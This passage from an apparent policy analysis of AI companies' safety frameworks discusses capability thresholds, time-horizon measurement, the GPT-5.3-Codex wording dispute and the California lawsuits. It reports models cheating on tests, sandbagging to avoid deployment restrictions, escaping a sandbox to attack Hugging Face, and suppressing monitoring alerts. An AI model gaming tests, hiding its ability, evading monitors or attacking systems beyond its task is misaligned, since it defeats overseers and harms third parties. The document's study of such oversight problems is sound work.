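| Seven months | 14.7 hours | 19.8 hours |

A company that dislikes low thresholds can therefore raise them by preparing safeguards earlier and testing more often. With a four-month doubling time, monthly tests and safeguards already in place, the trigger could be as high as 22 hours.

The doubling time is probably the more reliable part of the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, which would put the trigger in this example between 8.4 and 10.4 hours. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and the upper figure would use up nearly all of a factor of 1.5, leaving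 little to allow for poor prompts or scaffolds. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If tests understated the horizon by that much, the trigger would have to be about 6 hours. The source is a pseudonymous blog post whose author says that AI wrote practically all of the code, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

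The formula also assumes that progress is smooth, but a single new model can jump well past the trend, as the capture-the-flag results suggest. Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes could be too short for models that work on longer tasks, and the resulting trigger would be lower than necessary.

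### When the measure gives three answers

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good example of how the measure itself can fail. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

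- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it trusts its tests.

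All three estimates exceed a 9.4-hour trigger, so a developer using that threshold would have to act however it scored the cheating. With a 40-hour threshold, whether it had to act would depend on the scoring, because the standard estimate of 11.3 hours is well below the threshold and the other two are above it. A safety margin can therefore make a rule less sensitive to measurement disputes, as well as giving the developer time, but it doesn't always. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, the trigger would be 14.7 hours, and the standard estimate would not meet it.

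None of the scoring methods is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly. It also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, which is bad for a trigger meant to catch misaligned models. Counting a cheat as a success overstates the model's ability at the task, although skill at finding flaws in a test environment is relevant to whether the model could escape supervision.

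The developer should at least decide how to score the results before it sees them. For a misalignment trigger, it could use the highest estimate unless it has independent evidence that this is too high. METR had some evidence of that kind for Sol. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

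### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful when models can do nearly all of its tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. An estimate near 40 hours therefore rests on very few tasks, while METR has more data around a 9.4-hour trigger. This is another reason to set the threshold well below the dangerous level.

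METR has since added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If this second-hand account is right, the best models are already near the 40 hours in the worked example, which is a reason not to treat that number as a real danger level. METR's staff do not think longer tasks have solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

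OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability goes beyond the test. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the relevant material in training. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, and also had experts assess the model.

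Benchmarks can also overstate ability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizon exaggerates the length of task that AI can complete in practice, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal work, in which the task length that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If the real horizon were half the measured one, the under-measurement factor would be 0.5 and the trigger in the worked example would rise to about 28 hours.

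This is a serious objection to using the horizon as a measure of general usefulness. It seems weaker for a hacking or escape trigger, because much of that work also has a clear test of success, such as whether an attack gets into the system. A developer could reasonably use different factors for different dangers.

Switching to another general measure would not necessarily help. Perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, does not depend on a stock of long tasks, so models should not outgrow it in the same way. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold would therefore need its own margin for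 the improvements that perplexity misses, and that margin might grow as reasoning methods improved. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published values on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its ability, is harder to allow for than ordinary measurement error. A fixed factor can cover testers who fail to get the best out of a model, but not a model that can lower its score by any amount. With a factor of 1.5, a developer would assume that a model scoring 8 hours had a real horizon of 12. If the model was sandbagging, the real figure could be 12, 40 or 200. A model with information about the threshold would have most reason to score just below it, and evaluation awareness would help it detect when it was being tested.

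Sandbagging is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad result. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also scored slightly lower on some biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz said this made him worry about sandbagging, though mostly because he worries about it in general. A small drop is weak evidence, because scores vary between runs and a company may have changed how the model was trained. But if a newer, otherwise stronger model does worse on a dangerous-capability test, it should at least have to pass further checks before the developer relies on the result.

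When testers cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI also suggests assuming a conservative upper bound, but its framework does not explain how to calculate one.

The developer could set aside the suspect result and extrapolate from the last model whose results it trusts. If that model had a measured horizon of 5 hours six months ago, and horizons double every four months, the new model's horizon should be about 14 hours, which is already above the 9.4-hour trigger. A conservative bound would have to be higher than this central estimate, perhaps by enough to cover the largest jump the developer has seen between two models. But the bound keeps rising with time, so every later model will exceed the threshold by assumption unless the developer finds a test it can trust.

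That may be the right outcome, because a developer that cannot tell how capable its model is should not be allowed to assume the model is weak.

### Acting without proof

Even without sandbagging, many results will be ambiguous. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed dangers). When tests can't achieve both, the developer needs a rule for doubtful cases. It could act only when the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or act unless the evidence rules this out.

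A developer that waits for proof acts only when the whole confidence interval is above the threshold, while one that follows the "cannot rule out" rule acts when any part of the interval is above it. The following table applies both rules to a 9.4-hour trigger and includes an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes.

| Model and scoring | Interval | Act only if crossing is shown | Act unless crossing is ruled out |
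|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 5 to 40 hours | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes |

The "cannot rule out" rule does not always require extra safeguards. Even the top of the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the strictest of the three triggers calculated above, so a developer following the rule could have continued without them. For Sol under the standard scoring, the two rules lead to opposite decisions.

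The "cannot rule out" rule also gives the developer a better incentive to test well. Under this rule, a company must act unless it can rule out the danger, so it has a reason to improve its tests. If it had to act only on proof, poor testing would work in its favour, because vague results never prove anything.

This rule's main weakness appears once models become too capable for the available tests to rule out much. The rule then applies to every leading model, and its safeguards become a standing requirement. This is tolerable if the safeguards are fairly undemanding, but a company facing an indefinite halt would be under great pressure to reinterpret the rule.

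### How developers have applied the rule

OpenAI's 2025 framework does not clearly adopt either rule. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", results that suggest a model may have reached a capability level, but OpenAI doesn't publish them in the framework or say how much margin they include. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the real threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation. OpenAI does not say which protections apply during that investigation if the level in question is High. It is stricter at the Critical level, where it requires additional safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical as well as those that already have.

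OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" rule to Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company nevertheless tightened its security, began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses for misalignment and risky actions, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had also told the US government it planned to delay the release.

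OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, so the alarm was correct. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent another 25 days developing a Critical model without the stricter controls. This is only one case, so it does not show how often such alarms will be right.

OpenAI says its decision applies the same principle it used in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it explained how it would strengthen its safeguards. Google DeepMind has gone further by writing the rule into both of its instrumental reasoning levels.

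### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm can lead a company to delay a product, divert staff and computing power to safeguards, and lose customers to a rival that did not stop. Constantin reported an overhead of roughly 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, which OpenAI incurs whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

Safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that did not appear related to cybersecurity. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, so most defenders had to wait for a tool that could have helped them find and fix vulnerabilities. Staff might also take the trigger less seriously after repeated false alarms.

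The case for accepting some of them is that a missed danger can cost far more. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of acting when it has not, and M the expected cost of failing to act when it has. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the developer should act when:

> p > F / (F + M)

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a model that is over the threshold and lacks the right safeguards has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage, M, is then $10 billion. If a false alarm costs $1 billion, the developer should act once it thinks there is about a 9% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. These numbers are invented, but waiting for proof would make sense only if severe harm were very unlikely or false alarms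 were very expensive.

The calculation also does not account for who bears the losses. Much of the loss from a false alarm falls on the developer, while most of the damage from a missed danger would fall on other people. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too high. This is a reason to fix the threshold in advance rather than leave it to whoever is responsible for the release date.

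If better tests later show that an alarm was false, the company can also lift the restrictions and recover some of the lost time, but it cannot undo an attack. It can further reduce the harm from false alarms by matching its first response to the strength of the evidence. At 9.4 hours in the worked example, it mainly needs to start building safeguards and test more often, and it can save the more disruptive measures for stronger evidence or riskier uses of the model.

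OpenAI now appears to accept this trade for at least some of its rules. In November 2026, it said that its new safety requirements slowed releases but gave it more confidence to proceed.

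## How a vague trigger weakens a policy

A developer can set a threshold carefully and still disagree with outsiders about what the rule requires once a model reaches it. OpenAI had such a dispute in February 2026 over the phrase "in conjunction with".

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code and the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, presented this as a precaution. The model had met OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. In one, a set of attack scenarios on simulated networks, it completed 80%, against 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI considered strong results on all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. It therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was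 High but could not rule this out, and it announced that it was activating the associated safeguards.

At that level, the framework's safeguards include protection against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without it. The group argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

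OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. The company acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal deployment. The two sides therefore largely agreed about what OpenAI had in place but disagreed about whether the framework required more.

OpenAI responded in a note in the same system card: "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous." It said the words "in conjunction with" meant that a model needed misalignment safeguards only if it had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that future versions of the framework would make this more explicit. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so by its reading the model did not need those safeguards.

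### Where the phrase appears

The disputed words come from the main table of OpenAI's 2025 framework. Its entry for High cybersecurity has three relevant columns, summarised here.

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
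| Associated risk | Attackers can carry out existing kinds of cyberattack on a larger scale. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could leave OpenAI unable to control its other risks |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to cyberdefence |

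The phrase is in the column that describes the risk. The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy, but it does say that safeguards against misuse apply to external deployment and safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment. Because the column states those conditions, a reader would naturally conclude that leaving out one for autonomy was deliberate. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that after reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

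There is still a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. The only risk that requires misalignment safeguards is the one whose description begins with the disputed phrase. A model that cannot act alone for long does not pose that risk, so it would not need those safeguards. The framework's procedure for choosing safeguards also supports this reading, because OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm, then picks safeguards for each. The entry on long-range autonomy in its research list, which includes a potential requirement for a misalignment safeguards report, also looks like the same two-part test.

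Other parts of the framework count against this reading. OpenAI says it could argue that a misaligned model is safe because the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. That argument would go in a safeguards report, with evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to review, so it does not suggest that OpenAI could skip the report. The two-part test in the research list would also have a purpose on the Midas Project's reading, because it would extend the requirement to models that were High in biology or self-improvement.

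Overall, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible and perhaps true, but a company that publishes a rule for itself should expect readers to hold it to the wording.

### An autonomy test that OpenAI did not have

OpenAI's reading also made the requirement depend on something it could not measure well. OpenAI wrote in the system card, "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy." It relied instead on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing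 tasks autonomously.

Some evidence in the system card makes the judgement look less secure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI observed that the model made coherent progress through multi-step operations, which suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Neither finding shows that the model could have carried out a severe attack by itself. It failed the hardest scenarios on the simulated networks. Irregular, an AI security company, separately tested it on multi-stage operations, and it solved none of the challenges.

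A bigger problem is that the two conditions overlap. A model can be High in cybersecurity because it automates cyber operations from end to end, and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack carried out without human direction. A model that met the first description would nearly meet the second. But OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to each. It wrote that it treated the model as High because it could not rule out end-to-end automation, and that it did not apply the safeguard because it did not yet have evidence of long-range autonomy. With the tests it had, it would have had trouble ruling out long-range autonomy as well.

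The system card also includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. When Apollo instructed the model to sabotage other AI models in short, sandboxed tasks, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that gains like this could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI had partly relied on such an argument to justify not needing the safeguard. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, comparable to those of earlier models, but the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions testing its capabilities, in some cases while reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. These results are compatible with OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence the model was inclined to steal its own weights or sabotage research, but they were a reason for caution about a judgement that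 relied on proxy tests.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Critical level

The question came up again in July, at a higher level of danger. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents (copies of the models working with some independence) coordinated it, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

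Several critics thought the models might have met the Critical definition, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt their development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted Calvin as saying that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition supported that view. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, but said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

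A model meets the definition of Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Johnston conceded that the first criterion was open to dispute. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily tell whether the vulnerabilities used in July covered the required range of severity, and the criterion might only be met by flaws that give an attacker much deeper control of a computer.

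The second route looks like a closer match, but its terms are also vague. OpenAI's table does not define a hardened target or explain how new a strategy must be to count as novel. The wording also implies that someone gives the model a goal and the model works out the attack. This fits misuse better than it fits the July incident, when the models had a test to complete and attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. A strict reader could therefore say that the second route does not describe what happened, even though a model that chooses its own target is surely no less worrying than one that needs a person to choose it.

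OpenAI had judged Sol to be below Critical before the incident. Six weeks after disclosing the attack, it named Astra as its first Critical model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had argued in July that if such an attack did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

The incident also weakened OpenAI's February defence. By the time it happened, the company was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and its models had reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's own reading now required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI might still have avoided the requirement, because it applies to "large-scale internal deployment", another undefined term. Hundreds of agents running for days is large by most standards, but they were taking part in a test, and the table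 leaves room to argue that an evaluation is not a deployment.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic had a similar problem with its trigger for AI research. Until February 2026, that trigger was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. As its models improved, Anthropic had to keep judging whether they could do this.

An entry-level researcher's job has no fixed list of tasks that a model could pass or fail. A model might write code faster than any junior colleague but fail to notice that an experiment had gone wrong. If the trigger requires the model to do the job "fully", that one weakness could decide whether the trigger has been met. Benchmarks mostly cover the parts of the job that are easy to mark. The rest requires judgement, and the people best placed to judge are researchers who use the model every day but work for the company that wants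 to keep developing it.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to declare that its models lacked the capabilities in question. Crossing certain thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that the company actually made unreasonable calls. Gallagher was writing from the Midas Project's side of these disputes, but Karnofsky's account of the pressure carries some weight because he helped create the policy.

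In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety requirements. This presumably relieved some of the pressure, because a ruling that a model had crossed a threshold would now have milder consequences for the company. The AI research threshold is not much easier to apply than before. It now covers models that could automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, and people can disagree about what is dramatic just as they can about what is entry-level.

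### What vagueness costs

In each of these cases, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant, and one possible reading would have delayed its work or made it more expensive. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships. Even staff acting in good faith will probably find the lenient reading more natural after working for months towards a release, and they may not notice the stricter one until a critic raises it.

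Definitions that join several vague terms make this worse, because a company can deny that a model has met the trigger by disputing any one of them. The first route to Critical requires exploits of all severity levels, in many systems, which must be both hardened and critical. Suppose that a neutral judge would think each of these four conditions 80% likely to be satisfied, and that the judgements are independent. The probability that the model satisfies all four is then:

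> 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

A model that probably meets each condition would therefore probably fail to meet the whole definition. The conditions are correlated, which raises the chance of meeting them all, and the second route gives the model another way to qualify. But adding a qualifying word to make a trigger more exact may also make it much harder to meet.

The timing of a clarification also matters. OpenAI clarified its framework almost ten months after publishing it, in the same document that announced the first model the clarification would help. When a clarification arrives on release day, outsiders cannot tell whether it is sincere or was chosen to suit the model. If OpenAI had published the same sentence in the autumn of 2025, critics could have called the rule too weak, but they could not have suspected the company of fitting it to a result. The Midas Project argued similarly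 that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Vague wording also makes a breach very hard to prove. Google has committed to new evaluations whenever a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had also run new ones. Gallagher suspects that the update was running on a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Outsiders could see a large jump on one benchmark, but they could not show that it was "material" in Google's sense or establish what Google had tested.

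By contrast, xAI set a numerical limit of 50% dishonesty on the MASK benchmark. About a week after publishing the rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. This excuse was weak, since a coding model that acts with some independence may pose a greater risk of loss of control. But because the limit was numerical, anyone could see the conflict, and xAI had to defend an exception it had not written down.

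Lastly, a vague trigger can delay preparation. OpenAI's staff can keep its promise to start work on safeguards early only if they know which safeguards the threshold requires. The Midas Project read the trigger as requiring working misalignment safeguards before OpenAI put its first High cyber model into large-scale internal use. OpenAI's own reading allowed it to wait, and in February it said it was "accelerating work" on evaluations, safeguards and operating procedures. The Hugging Face attack came about five months later. It is unclear whether stricter safeguards for internal use would have prevented the attack, because they might not have covered a test. But OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to finish them earlier under the Midas Project's reading.

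### The case for leaving room

Developers have serious reasons not to specify everything exactly. The science of measuring dangerous capabilities is young, and a number chosen today may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Decisions under OpenAI's framework are therefore based on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound each test is. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has made a similar argument about legislation. According to Gallagher, he thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones.

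This argument is strongest for the measurement itself. OpenAI used judgement well when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The company knew that its tests left out important parts of a real attack, such as defenders who fight back, and it chose caution without waiting for a conclusive result. Under a rule that required a particular score on a test of complete attacks, the model might not have counted as High.

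The February dispute, however, was about whether OpenAI intended misalignment safeguards to depend on long-range autonomy. OpenAI could have answered that in one sentence in April 2025 without knowing anything more about how to measure autonomy. The same is true of whether an evaluation counts as internal deployment, or whether xAI's honesty limit covers coding models. A developer can be unsure how to measure a capability and still be clear about which models the rule covers, what the company must do, and who bears the burden of proof. Immature science therefore justifies much less vagueness than there is in developers' frameworks.

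Companies may also game fixed numbers. If a company's model must score below 50% on a benchmark, the company may train it to do well on that benchmark without making it more honest in general. Gallagher reports that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. One score cannot show that xAI trained towards the target, but it illustrates the problem.

A company can game a vague rule too, simply by arguing for a different reading of it. Gaming a benchmark requires changing the model or the tests, which takes effort and may leave evidence. Developers can also make a precise rule harder to game by using several tests, keeping some of them private, and replacing any they have trained on. OpenAI required strong results on three different cyber tests before it would consider a High rating, although this makes the rule less cautious if a model can avoid the rating by doing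 badly on one.

The best argument for discretion may be that some events are hard to foresee. Few people drafting a framework in 2025 would have described hundreds of agents leaving a test to attack another company, and a rule limited to foreseen cases might have missed it. This justifies letting the developer act before the written trigger is met, but not letting it do nothing once the trigger has been met. A framework can let the developer add safeguards at its own discretion but remove one only through an amendment published before the relevant test results are known. It can also state that the company will follow the stricter reading of any unclear clause until it has amended the text. Similarly, courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it.

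Under this approach, a company will sometimes follow a stricter reading that nobody intended, and spend time and money on protections that do little. If OpenAI's account of its intentions is true, GPT-5.3-Codex would have been such a case. OpenAI could have limited the loss by amending the framework as soon as it noticed the problem, and the extra safeguards would have been useful a few months later anyway.

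If crossing a line would force a company to stop while its rivals continued, its staff will feel the pressure that Karnofsky described, even if the line is a number. But with a number, they would have to argue about the test, and outsiders could at least follow the argument.

### When the law binds a developer to its own text

Until 2026, a developer in the United States that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 took effect that January. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the nation's first law regulating frontier AI developers. The frameworks it makes binding must cover catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about whether a developer has complied.

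The dispute over three words therefore raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. If such a case reached court, a judge would decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's explanation of what it had meant would be only one piece of evidence.

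Vagueness could still help the company, because a regulator has to show that the developer broke its framework, and that is difficult if the text has more than one reasonable reading. Under a law of this kind, a developer that writes "we will halt development if the model scores above 60%" takes on a legal risk that one writing "we will take appropriate measures" largely avoids. The law does not set a minimum that a framework must promise. Johnston told Nolan that it basically asks a company to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed.

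Companies therefore have an incentive to promise less, and Anthropic seems to have responded to it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. One can defend keeping the two documents separate, because a company that expected a lawsuit over every sentence of its main policy might write a shorter and vaguer one. But the separation means that the law enforces only the document that commits Anthropic to little.

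In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, whose loss-of-control tiers carry no specific response. If SB 53 now binds OpenAI to that document instead, breaking the Preparedness Framework might not by itself violate the requirement to follow a published framework, although a false statement about compliance could still cause trouble. This may be why Nolan's reporting differs between the two disputes. In February, she described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. In July, she called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment and noted that EU law required companies to have such a policy.

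The EU's Code of Practice imposes broadly similar duties on the developers that sign it. In a letter written before SB 53 became law, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. This would have spared companies from meeting overlapping rules, but it would also have given the state less reason to check whether a developer had done what its framework required.

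SB 53's penalties are modest, at most $1 million per violation, while Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. A fine of that size would not offset the commercial value of releasing a leading model even a few days earlier, though a finding that a company had broken its safety promises might do more harm by damaging its reputation or its dealings with governments.

### California's suit against OpenAI

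California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. It brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. The case does not appear to depend on whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, because the state can win on either ground without proving that a model was High or Critical.

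The state's case rests largely on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI gave assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", but in the context of its promises about monitoring and secure test environments. Those promises are much easier to compare with events than the definition of Critical is.

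Some of the alleged facts do overlap with the framework. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The framework's table describes a very similar danger beside the disputed phrase. It could therefore help show that OpenAI had foreseen the risk, even if nobody asks the court to decide which safeguards the framework required.

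The state has asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, a defendant would need 400 proven violations to owe the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. More importantly, California wants a court order changing how OpenAI works and wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

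Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their systems. If a court accepted that argument, a developer could lose the case even if it had fully followed its framework.

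## Showing that a model is safe and asserting it

After a model meets a trigger, the developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Most companies can point to tests in which the model behaved well, but these tests show that the model is safe only if an unsafe model would probably have produced different results. Otherwise, the company is merely asserting that its model is safe, however many tests it ran.

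OpenAI used to rely on evidence that falls short of this standard. Under its 2023 framework, it checked its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. But a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on those tests whether or not a determined person could get around the refusals. In the 2025 version, OpenAI called this approach flawed and said it would instead assess how effective each safeguard is.

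### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, makes the standard exact. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass its alignment test 99% of the time. Let m be the probability that a misaligned model would also pass. If the model passes, the probability that it is misaligned becomes:

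> (0.1 × m) / (0.1 × m + 0.9 × 0.99)

If a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model is misaligned from 10% to about 9.2%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers that probability to about 1.1%. The developer sees the same result in both cases and could describe it the same way in a system card.

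The test would have to catch about 91% of misaligned models to bring the probability of misalignment down to 1%, and about 99% to bring it down to 0.1%. A developer cannot easily find out whether its test is that good, because it has no supply of misaligned models to try the test on. The developer can train a model to misbehave and see whether the test catches it, but that model may act quite differently from one that became misaligned by accident.

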